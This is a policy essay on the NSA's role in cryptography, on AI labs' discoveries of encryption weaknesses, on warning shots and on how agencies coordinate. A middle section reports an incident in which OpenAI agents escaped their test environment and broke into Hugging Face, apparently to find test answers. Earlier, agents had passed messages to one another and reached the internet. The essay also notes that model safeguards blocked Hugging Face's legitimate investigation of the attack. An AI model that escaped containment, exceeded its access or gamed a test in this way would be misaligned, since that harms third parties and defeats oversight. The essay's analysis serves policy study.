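Ten bodies sit on the board: the Defense, State, Treasury, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the CIA, ODNI and the White House budget office. The NSA takes part through Defense. Members consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether the maker can fix it. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence and policing, and also consider the effects on American companies and foreign relations. The board can also choose an intermediate option, such as telling users how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw.

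Officials do disclose software flaws they could exploit. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) quoted one as saying that the government had surrendered "some really exquisite capabilities". In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review. But that figure does not account for severity, and the few flaws the agency kept may have been the most dangerous.

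The process also has gaps. A confidentiality agreement with a company or foreign partner can prevent disclosure, and a president can rewrite the charter without Congress. Britain's GCHQ has the same two missions, but the head of its defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre, chairs the committee for the hardest cases, which gives the defenders more influence than they have on the American board.

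### The length of the DES key

The NSA's two missions have also affected public encryption standards. In the 1970s the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, wanted a cipher to protect unclassified government data and commercial records. IBM offered one, and the Bureau asked the NSA to help evaluate it. The cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

A cipher's key is the secret number that unlocks a message. An attacker can try every possible key, and each extra bit (binary digit) doubles the work. According to a declassified NSA history by Thomas Johnson, the agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Trying every 56-bit key takes 256 times as much work as trying every 48-bit key, and 1/256 as much as trying every 64-bit key.

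The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could find a DES key in about a day. Few organizations other than intelligence agencies could have paid for one. By 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, could do it in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

The cipher's internal tables, where critics also suspected the NSA had hidden a weakness, protected DES against a method of attack that academics published only around 1990. IBM's Don Coppersmith disclosed in 1994 that the designers had known about the method and had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA. The agency had helped strengthen DES against sophisticated attacks while pressing for a key short enough for a well-funded attacker to find by trying every possibility. Outsiders were right to worry about the key, but in 1977 they could not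 check the NSA's reasons for the key length or the tables.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

The second case did more damage to trust. Encryption depends on random numbers, because anyone who can predict them may be able to work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted. A year later two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the generator's constants could have kept a secret value that would let them predict its output. They did not accuse the NSA of doing so, and NIST left the generator in its standard.

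In September 2013, newspapers citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. That month, NIST advised against using the Dual_EC_DRBG algorithm, and it removed the algorithm from its revised standard in 2015. NIST's outside advisers recommended hiring more cryptographers so that the agency could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. In 2016, NIST adopted formal principles for developing its cryptographic standards openly.

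No one has publicly proved that the NSA held the secret value. Michael Wertheimer, a former NSA research director, wrote in 2015 that the agency's failure to drop its support after the 2007 warning was "regrettable". The same year, the network company Juniper found unauthorized code in its firewalls. Researchers found that intruders had replaced a constant in Juniper's version of the generator, which would have let them read protected traffic. A weakness that helps one country's spies can therefore also be used by foreign spies.

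### What the AI companies found

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two new attacks, neither of which affected systems in use. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their later findings private. In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), the companies confirmed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption protecting the internet. They had reported these to the government and consulted officials on what to disclose and when. Their statement did not mention a pause.

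The reports of a pause rely on unnamed sources. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and keep any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters then reported that Google had also paused its research and that the NSA was considering stricter rules, in a story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Under those rules, AI researchers would need government security clearances for sensitive work on encryption, and the NSA would see significant findings first.

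Some retellings, including *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026), described the request as an "order". The table separates what is confirmed from what is only reported.

| Point | Evidence |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses and told the government | Confirmed by both companies; three federal bodies confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries |
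| Both companies restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to their models | Their joint statement |
| They told CAISI as well as the NSA | VandeHei |
| The government asked for a pause | Unnamed sources, who mostly attribute the request to the NSA; VandeHei attributes it to the administration |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all paused | Two unnamed people in Geo News; VandeHei found it unclear whether all did |
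| The NSA is considering clearances and a first look | The same two people; it is unclear whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them |
| The NSA has slowed unreleased models | VandeHei only, with no models named |

OpenAI's Sam Altman came closest to confirming a government role. He said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies do such work and "who sees what when". His comment supports government control but doesn't establish what the NSA asked for.

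### Two notices on one day

On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems, which include classified networks, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI said their findings do not affect NIST's standards for this kind of encryption. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director said jointly the same day that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA's own notice, however, described "a significant threat". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) said Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

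The claims that the danger is significant and that it is not immediate are probably compatible. In the fuller wording reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the NSA combined the AI findings with the existing danger from quantum computers and pointed out that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. A danger can be significant for secrets that must be kept for decades without being immediate for everyone else.

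The NSA can be more alarmed than a bank regulator even if they agree on how long current encryption will last. Under a rule from the mathematician Michele Mosca, data is at risk if *x* + *y* > *z*, where *x* is the number of years it must stay secret, *y* is the number of years it takes to switch to new encryption, and *z* is the number of years the old encryption will last. If switching takes four years, an intelligence file that must stay secret for 25 years needs 29 years of protection, while a payment card that expires in three years needs seven. If the old encryption lasts ten years, it will protect the card but not the file.

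In one statement, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, urged organizations with sensitive data to move faster and recommended a "measured approach" for most users, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

NIST, which sets American civilian standards, said much less. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) notes that NIST's only statement appeared late on 3 December, named no algorithms and was not linked from its home page. Soghoian called the NSA the most useful source of technical information, even though many cryptographers distrust it. NIST had spent years becoming less dependent on the NSA's advice, yet the public again had to rely on the NSA to learn what to do.

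### The case for letting the NSA decide

The NSA's best claim is its expertise. VandeHei called it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test leading models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can verify a complete attack by running the code, but checking a subtle speed-up still takes human experts. NSA staff may also know of classified work on the same problem, as they did with DES.

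There is a good case for secrecy, at least at first, because attackers can use a published weakness immediately, while defenders may need years to replace their equipment. Intelligence officials also feared that China could steal the companies' work, according to VandeHei, and pausing the research limits how much there is to steal.

The NSA can also act quickly because it already has secure facilities and cleared staff. It issued its public warning sooner than the companies had expected. But the private conversations had begun in the summer, so it is hard to judge how fast the whole response was without knowing when the companies made each discovery.

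### The case against

Unlike a purely defensive agency, the NSA benefits from secrecy, because it could exploit weak systems to spy on others while they wait to learn which systems are weak. There is no public evidence that it has done this in 2026, and its warning will push many targets towards stronger encryption. But according to Wheatley, Soghoian told Reuters that with the NSA "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield".

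Outsiders cannot easily tell which mission is guiding the NSA when it keeps an encryption weakness secret, because secrecy at first gives the agency time either to repair vulnerable systems or to exploit them. The two missions should lead to different choices once a repair is available, since there is then less defensive reason to stay silent. A deadline for disclosure would therefore be a better safeguard than a promise of good intentions, especially if officials outside the NSA had to approve any extension.

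The proposed first look would let the NSA study a finding before other departments knew about it, an advantage the agency lacks under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under that process, other departments have a vote on whether to disclose a flaw that reaches the board. The public does not know whether the board considered the 2026 discoveries. The warning resembles one of the board's intermediate options, because it gave users ways to protect themselves without identifying the weakness.

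Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award, made the best-known case against a pause. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing discovery. She argued that people come to trust encryption when it survives open attempts to break it, and that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on that. OpenAI and Anthropic cited her in their statement, which suggests they did not want a long pause, regardless of what Altman thought of the government's authority.

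Her argument about rivals is strong. According to Geo News, the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that gap also applies to research on encryption, the pause may already have used up most of the lead. Federal agencies have until 2030 to finish switching, and a pause by three American companies is unlikely to stop others from making the same discoveries before then. Her argument about theft is weaker because spies cannot steal a discovery that no one has made.

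The pause may also stop researchers from testing the new encryption standards. In July, Green argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at attacking encryption, because the world was still choosing its new standards (quoted in Willison, 2026). A weakness is much easier to fix before everyone has switched. A narrower restriction could keep attacks on current systems secret while letting companies test the new standards, although the same methods of attack might work on both.

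Clearances would also cause a problem for AI companies, which employ many foreign researchers. Geo News reported a fear that some could lose access to their own work. The government has long required clearances for people doing sensitive work on its behalf, but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. Officials seem to be extending a familiar procedure to a case it was not designed for, as with the export order in June.

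In 1981 a study group that included academics recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes but not compel them. The same arrangement might protect the agency less today, because an AI company can withhold a finding from academics and the public indefinitely.

### Whether the NSA slows unreleased models

The encryption episode lends some support to VandeHei's report that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models, which he compared to a secret regulatory regime. The companies have confirmed that they found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and consulted the government about them. If the reports of a pause are right, the NSA can influence leading developers without a formal order, even though its role under the June executive order does not include blocking a release.

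But the NSA reportedly asked for a pause in research, and a company could stop looking for weaknesses in encryption without delaying its next model. The new safeguards are closer to what VandeHei described because they limit what models will do for users, but the companies did not attribute them to an NSA demand.

VandeHei also attributed the rejected and withdrawn models to the administration as a whole, not to the NSA. Some of those cases may already be public, such as the June withdrawal of Fable and Mythos and the limited first release of GPT-5.6. If VandeHei counted these, there may be fewer secret interventions than the article implies. It would help if a developer named another model and the date it was delayed, or if the NSA published a yearly count of the releases it had asked companies to postpone.

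## Whether a warning shot leads to action

AI companies told the government about the encryption weaknesses privately, before any known attack had used them. Many people who worry about AI expect governments to act decisively only after a more public incident, and they are counting on such a warning shot. A plausible one came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company.

### The hopeful argument

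The hope depends on five steps, each open to an objection:

1. An alarming incident happens before any catastrophe. But the first serious failure could be the catastrophe.
2. Someone notices it. But the people closest to it may have grown used to smaller failures, or several organizations may each hold part of the evidence.
3. Officials read it as evidence of a general danger. But a warning shot does limited harm by definition, so they can dismiss it as one company's mistake.
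4. An agency treats the danger as its job. But the danger may fall outside every agency's mission, or several agencies may each take the part they know.
5. That agency has a response that fits. But its standard procedures exist for other problems.

If each of the five steps has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance that all five happen is about 33 per cent (0.8⁵).

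### How organizations miss warnings

NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on a cold morning in January 1986, although engineers had known for years about damage to the rubber rings that sealed its booster rockets. The rings failed and seven astronauts died. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed NASA's rules, contrary to the usual explanation that they had knowingly put the schedule ahead of safety.

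Engineers first found a damaged ring in 1981, after the shuttle's second flight. The design was supposed to prevent this, so they studied the damage, decided the joint still had a margin of safety, and flew again. Each safe return made such damage look more ordinary, and they later accepted worse. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

Diane Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organization's structure keeps people from knowing things, even when nobody is hiding anything. Staff see their own part of the work, and reports get shorter as they move up. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters argued against flying in such cold weather, but NASA's most senior managers didn't hear about their objections before liftoff.

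The 9/11 Commission found that evidence was divided both between and within agencies. By March 2000 the CIA had information that Nawaf al-Hazmi, an al-Qaeda member, had flown to Los Angeles, but nobody put him on a watchlist until August 2001. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix sent headquarters a memo warning about extremists at flight schools. A month later, FBI agents in Minnesota who had not seen the memo arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a suspicious flight student. The Commission concluded that no one was in charge of combining such information. Since the Phoenix and Minnesota agents both worked for the FBI, better sharing between agencies would have solved only part of the problem.

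### When disasters change policy

Noticing a disaster does not guarantee a response. In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He studied them as "focusing events", which suddenly draw the attention of officials and the public to a problem. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) restates his definition of a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare. The event must also do harm or reveal possible future harm, the harm must be concentrated on a particular place or group, and officials and the public must learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland calls such events "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention one will get.

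The Exxon Valdez oil spill of March 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. School shootings in the United States also get enormous attention but often lead to no new policy, partly because rival groups flood the debate with their own accounts of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues add that a single event seldom leads to change, which more often follows a series of similar events. Even when a new law passes, it may only send more money to existing programmes, so it doesn't prove that anyone has learned much.

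### Soares's argument and the replies

The best-known case for pessimism is *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares treated COVID-19 as a practice run for AI. He had urged people to use the pandemic to press for a ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. He thought this should be easy because the research had few supporters and little money behind it, whereas AI has an enormous industry. Yet governments kept funding the research after the pandemic killed millions. Soares concluded that they were unlikely to do better on AI, which he considered a much harder problem.

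In the discussion on LessWrong, Daniel Kokotajlo replied that COVID-19 was just one example, and that a government can fail at one task while succeeding at a harder one. Another commenter suggested that slowing the spread of nuclear weapons was such a success. But Kaj Sotala recalled research by Anders Sandberg suggesting that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. If so, AI would be hard to restrict because many people want it.

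COVID-19 may also be the wrong comparison. DeLeo and colleagues argue that it did not fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because it developed over months, experts had expected something like it, and it affected the whole world. If they are right, the failure to ban gain-of-function research is weaker evidence about how governments would respond to a sudden AI incident.

The commenter LawrenceC thought governments would be most likely to take steps they already had a template for, such as sanctions or breaking up large companies. This view is close to Allison's organizational process model, and it gives reason to expect some action after a warning shot, but not necessarily useful action. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that almost nobody is planning what to do after one, even though planning is especially needed for ambiguous incidents.

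Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah expected a warning shot to change how AI companies behaved, which would not require a new law. They had never hoped mainly for government action.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster, made rough guesses of a 75 per cent chance of at least one warning shot, 50 per cent that people worried about AI would have a good plan, 35 per cent that they would have the influence to carry it out, and 5 per cent that the plan would make the difference between doom and a good future. Multiplied together, these give about 0.66 per cent. Now that an incident has happened, the first number could be 100 per cent, but the product would still be only about 0.9 per cent. Making the difference between doom and a good future is a far stricter standard than changing policy, but the calculation still shows that an incident achieves little by itself if the later steps are unlikely to succeed.

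### What people noticed in July

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards deliberately reduced. The models, running as agents, escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. No one had told them to do this. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly confirmed case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organization's systems entirely on their own. An independent review by the research institute METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

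The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, then announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI found signs of the escape only on 18 or 19 July and admitted its role on 21 July. For several days, Hugging Face had evidence of an attack and OpenAI had the records that explained it, much as two agencies had each held some of the clues before the attacks of September 2001.

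The government was lucky to learn of the breach. Covino and colleagues point out that no federal rule requires companies to report incidents involving their internal models, and that the breach probably fell below the reporting thresholds in state laws. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's systems, officials might never have found out.

OpenAI's staff had seen earlier warning signs, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, which summarizes the company's technical report. In May, agents in separate tests began leaving one another messages, and some agents reached the internet. Staff noticed and cut off their access. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the run continued. After a shutdown in early July, OpenAI restarted its tests on the 7th, about two days before the agents began their escape.

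This seems to fit Vaughan's normalization of deviance only in part. OpenAI's staff repaired each fault and carried on, but they had about two months and may have believed that each repair had worked. NASA's engineers reviewed the damaged rings repeatedly over several years and recorded why they considered the risk acceptable.

### An engineering mistake or a general danger

OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" for the company and the world. Others played it down. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* lists some of their reasons, including the reduced safeguards and the possibility that OpenAI had set up its test badly, but argues that these miss the point. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* found few people ready to acknowledge the implications.

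If a badly built test was the whole problem, agents tested elsewhere should mostly stay within their instructions. But the Washington Examiner reported that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within weeks, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported unauthorized actions in its own tests. These results make it more likely that the danger is general, but they also came from tests, so they do not show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

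OpenAI's own findings partly support both sides. It concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security, meaning that the agents had pursued their goal in ways nobody intended. But it also found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the settings of the public version of ChatGPT. The behaviour therefore seems real, but seems to depend heavily on how a company runs its models.

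### Who treated the breach as what

Officials mostly took up the part of the breach that their existing work covered. The last column is an inference from each body's approach.

| Body | Problem it took up | Known response by early December | What this may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | A possible crime | Received a report; no public action | Harm that no person intended |
| CISA | Network defence | Helped to publish voluntary practices in October | Why the agents attacked |
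| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general | Possible violations of consumer protection law | Subpoenas and a joint letter | Harm to people who are not customers |
| European Commission | A possible breach of the AI Act | Questions; reported plans for a formal investigation | Research tests, if the Act exempts them |
| White House | Companies' internal controls | A voluntary agreement | Penalties for breaking it |

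There is little evidence about the FBI's response. Lawfare reported that Hugging Face told law enforcement about the attack before OpenAI admitted its role, and Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* cited a Reuters report that the FBI knew before OpenAI noticed. The FBI declined to comment for Forlini's (2026) *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. It may have an open case, but a prosecution would probably be difficult because hacking laws usually depend on what a person meant to do, and no one at OpenAI had told the agents to attack.

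Former officials and private experts have explained the network-defence view better than CISA has. In Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*, one of them put the odds of a comparable federal incident at seven in ten. But most thought that existing security practices still applied, because the agents had used familiar techniques, only faster. That is sensible advice for a possible victim, who has to shut out an intruder whether it is a criminal or a lost test agent. But someone deciding whether the developer should keep training such agents also needs to know why the agents acted as they did.

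Consumer protection law is an odd fit, because the model that carried out most of the breach was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. But the law does let officials demand documents. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls had broken state law, according to Kanchwala in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. Fifteen state attorneys general also asked the company for more details in a letter that cited "red flags" inside OpenAI before the breach, according to *What Makes a Warning Shot?* In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic.

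The European Commission has a law written for AI, the AI Act, but it has also moved slowly. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers thought the Act's exemption for research covered this kind of testing. If they are right, the Act would not apply to a company's most dangerous experiments, even though it would apply to the models that company sells.

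The White House left it to the companies to fix the problem. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). The agreement has four points and focuses on independent audits and "robust internal controls" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump called it "morally binding". It is one page long and names no consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026).

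### Whether any agency owns misaligned behaviour

No American agency is known to have treated misaligned behaviour itself as its main task. NIST, the NSA and CISA came closest with their October guidance, whose definition of an "SI control incident" fits the July breach quite well. But the guidance is voluntary and covers preparing for and responding to incidents. Nobody has the job of finding out whether a company's next model is more inclined to behave this way, or the power to stop its training if it is.

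Like its British counterpart, CAISI cannot order a company to do anything, though it might seem the natural agency to handle a warning shot because it employs people who study how agents cheat on tests.

The government's responses to two incidents suggest that an agency's mission affects whether it acts on a warning. In June, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models over a narrow safeguard bypass with no reported victim. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, and no comparable order is publicly known. Export controls are an obvious tool when foreigners might misuse a model, but not when a company loses control of its own agents at home. The main alternative explanation is hostility to Anthropic. The two explanations would be easier to tell apart if an Anthropic model had caused the July breach.

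### What changed in five months

Soares predicted that warning shots would change little. Five months after the breach, his prediction holds up fairly well for the American government. The government has produced subpoenas, voluntary guidance and a voluntary agreement, but none of these requires companies to report future internal incidents.

Some of the activity would have happened anyway. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) connected the talks of 4 August to the recent incidents, but Trump had already ordered the safety framework under discussion on 2 June. The breach more plausibly influenced the September agreement, whose focus on internal controls fits what went wrong at OpenAI. The task force that Trump set up in the autumn is too new to judge.

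Hubinger and Shah's expectation has been more accurate. OpenAI restricted network access in its tests, isolated risky projects and increased monitoring. Staff are now supposed to get an alert within 30 minutes of a problem, and work pauses automatically if nobody resolves it. The company also plans to run its safety benchmarks on models it does not release. These measures directly address the failures of May and June. However, outsiders depend largely on OpenAI to learn whether it keeps the measures in place, and the measures do not bind its competitors.

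Five months is also a short time in politics. Congress took about 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the Exxon Valdez spill, though it had already been debating such a law for years. In September, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation of OpenAI. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reported that he called its leaders' decisions "reckless" and cited warnings that AI could threaten humanity's existence. He, at least, read the breach as a sign of a general danger. DeLeo and colleagues' finding about accumulated experience suggests that the later disclosures could matter more together than the July breach did alone. But DeLeo and colleagues warn that the opportunity usually closes when public attention moves on.

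### No response, the wrong problem and overreaction

A warning shot can fail to help in several ways, and they need different remedies.

The lack of a reporting rule is an example of warning shots not leading to action. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) calls the result "governance by streetlight", where officials deal with whatever they happen to hear about, and whatever developers keep secret stays unregulated. The July breach may have made this worse, because OpenAI's disclosure led to subpoenas and a Senate investigation of the company. Another company with a purely internal incident now has a reason to keep it secret. Requiring every large developer to report incidents would weaken that reason, especially if the penalty for hiding an incident were much worse than the consequences of reporting it.

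The August framework, which includes hacking tests before release, is an example of a government responding to a problem related to the July breach but different from it. The main model in the breach was never meant for release, so it could have done the same damage without reaching such a test. The tests also measure how well a model can hack when asked, but the July agents attacked without being asked. Covino and colleagues suggest applying the framework as soon as a company starts using a model internally. Models would then be tested early enough, but testers would still need a way to measure how agents behave when they think nobody is watching.

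Two months before the breach, the policy writer Dean Ball worried in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* that a vivid enough incident would make officials panic and regulate too heavily. The June takedown may have been an example of such an overreaction. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that officials who lack precise tools may end up choosing between a crackdown and doing nothing, so preparation would reduce the risk of both.

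Tighter safeguards on every public model would probably have been a bad response in July. Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with Anthropic's models, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work, Forlini reported. Hugging Face's staff then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Stricter safeguards on public models would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which were running inside the company with reduced safeguards, and could have left the next victim with even less help.

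## Coordination: one lead agency or several independent voices

After the July breach, several agencies took up the parts that resembled their usual work, and none took responsibility for the whole. One remedy is to put a single official in charge, as President Trump did in October when he created the Super Intelligence Force. The opposite remedy is to have several agencies examine the same evidence separately, so that one can catch what another misses.

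Coordination can mean sharing information, agreeing on what it means, or acting together, and agencies can manage one of these without the others. The NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office all knew about the companies' discoveries on encryption, yet their notices of 2 December left the public unsure how serious the danger was. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell. Bitcoin lost more than 20 per cent of its value, according to Wheatley, although rumours that AI was about to solve a famous problem in mathematics had also alarmed investors. Three days after the notices, the government and the companies issued coordinated statements, and a US official told people they "don't need to hoard food".

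### The case for overlap

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau defended having two agencies do the same job, which reformers often treat as waste. If each agency misses a danger one time in ten, and their failures are unrelated, both miss it only one time in 100. A government can build a fairly reliable system out of unreliable parts, as engineers do when they give a car two braking circuits.

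In *Parallel Systems* (1985), Jonathan Bendor tested the idea on public transport agencies in three American urban areas. He found that rivalry could give politicians more alternatives and expose weak plans. But overlap is hard to keep. Wilson observed that agencies dislike rivals, and an official looking for savings will see two similar offices as duplication.

Landau's argument was mostly about failing to do something necessary. C. F. Larry Heimann's *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993) applied the theory to NASA and added the opposite error, doing something that should not be done. If a shuttle launch needs approval from every unit, NASA will launch few unsafe shuttles but will delay many safe ones. If any one unit can approve a launch, NASA will delay few safe shuttles but will launch many unsafe ones. Whether more reviewers make an organization safer therefore depends on how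 it combines their votes.

### Three agencies and one danger

Suppose three agencies examine every warning sign independently. Each detects 60 per cent of real dangers and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of harmless cases. (These numbers are illustrative.)

If any one agency can trigger action, the government misses only the dangers that all three miss, which are 0.4³ = 6.4 per cent of the total, so it detects 93.6 per cent. But all three agencies stay quiet in only 0.9³ = 72.9 per cent of harmless cases, so the government acts on a false alarm in the other 27.1 per cent. If at least two agencies must agree, it detects 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 64.8 per cent of dangers.

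The last two columns of the table apply when the three agencies are not independent because, in half of all cases, they rely on the same source and reach the same verdict.

| Rule for acting | Dangers detected | False alarms | Detected, half shared | False alarms, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agency working alone | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 93.6% | 27.1% | 76.8% | 18.6% |
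| Two of three | 64.8% | 2.8% | 62.4% | 6.4% |
| All three | 21.6% | 0.1% | 40.8% | 5.1% |

If the agencies are independent, the two-of-three rule detects more dangers and raises fewer false alarms than a single agency. Choosing between two-of-three and any-one is harder. Out of 1,000 warning signs, 50 of them real, any-one detects about 14 more dangers than two-of-three but adds about 231 false alarms, or 16 for each extra danger. By the threshold rule, any-one is better only if missing a danger is more than 16 times as bad as acting on a false alarm.

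A government could use different rules for different responses. It could start further tests, which are cheap, whenever any one agency raises an alarm, but require two agencies to agree before it takes a model off the market.

### When backups fail together

The gains shrink when agencies share sources. If all three relied on the same evidence and read it the same way, every rule would give the same result as a single agency. In the American intelligence estimate of October 2002, the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested largely on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who was lying. Several agencies endorsed the claim, but their agreement added little because they were relying on the same source.

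Evidence about AI carries a similar risk because so much of it comes from the developers. If the NSA and CAISI both rely on a company's own account of its encryption findings, their agreement is weak evidence that the account is right. It would be stronger evidence if each agency ran its own tests, preferably with different methods. Different missions can help, because people trained to break codes and people trained to design measurements are less likely to make the same mistake.

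Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied accidents with nuclear weapons, set out further problems in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). Backups can share a fault. Challenger's booster joints each had two rubber rings, but the cold stiffened both. People also make less effort when they think someone else is checking. If each of the three agencies relaxed and detected only 40 per cent of dangers, the two-of-three rule would catch 35.2 per cent, far fewer than one attentive agency would. People may also take more risks because they trust the backup. For example, a developer might test a model less before releasing it because it expected the NSA to find any problem.

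Agencies are most likely to be neglectful and overconfident when they know others are checking the same model. A government can test for neglect by planting a known fault in a model and counting how many of its testers find it.

### What the post-9/11 reform achieved

The largest American attempt to centralize warning followed the attacks of September 2001. Amy Zegart, in *Spying Blind* (2007), counted 23 occasions when the CIA or the FBI might have disrupted the plot. She found that studies from the decade before the attacks had made 340 recommendations for reform, 268 of which led to no action. She blamed the agencies' routines and cultures, politicians who gained little from reform, and the way American government divides power.

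In 2004 Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence. Until then the CIA's director had also coordinated the other intelligence agencies, and so had presided over disputes in which the CIA took part, including the one over Iraq's aluminium tubes. The new director had no agency to defend but little power. The Pentagon kept the NSA and other large agencies, and the law protected department heads' existing authority. In 2009 Dennis Blair, then the director, tried to choose some of America's senior intelligence representatives abroad, but the CIA objected and the White House sided with it.

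The reform did not stop agencies from missing connections. In November 2009 a Nigerian banker warned the American embassy in Abuja about his son's extremism. On Christmas Day the son, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, boarded a flight to Detroit with a bomb that failed to explode properly. The National Counterterrorism Center, under the director, was responsible for combining such evidence. A Senate committee found 14 points at which the system had failed. This is only one case, and the public may never hear about the successes.

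There is better evidence that a central office can report disagreement fairly. In 2021 ODNI published the agencies' conflicting judgements on the origins of COVID-19, whereas in 2002 officials at first spoke about Iraq's aluminium tubes as if nobody disagreed. But embarrassment over Iraq may explain this improvement just as well as the creation of ODNI does.

The Cipher Brief published an argument that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence is most useful when it sets priorities and resolves disputes, and that new centres drew it into carrying out missions. A coordinator that starts running operations gains interests of its own to defend, and so finds it harder to judge other agencies' claims fairly.

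### Ways to combine agencies' judgements

A lead agency makes it clear who must act, but its mission can then limit which risks everyone considers. Britain assigns each type of emergency to a lead department, and the health department led its planning for pandemics. In its first report (2024), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that this planning had focused too much on influenza, and recommended abandoning the lead-department model for emergencies that affect the whole of society. The same objection applies to AI, because an incident could affect banks, hospitals and foreign relations at once.

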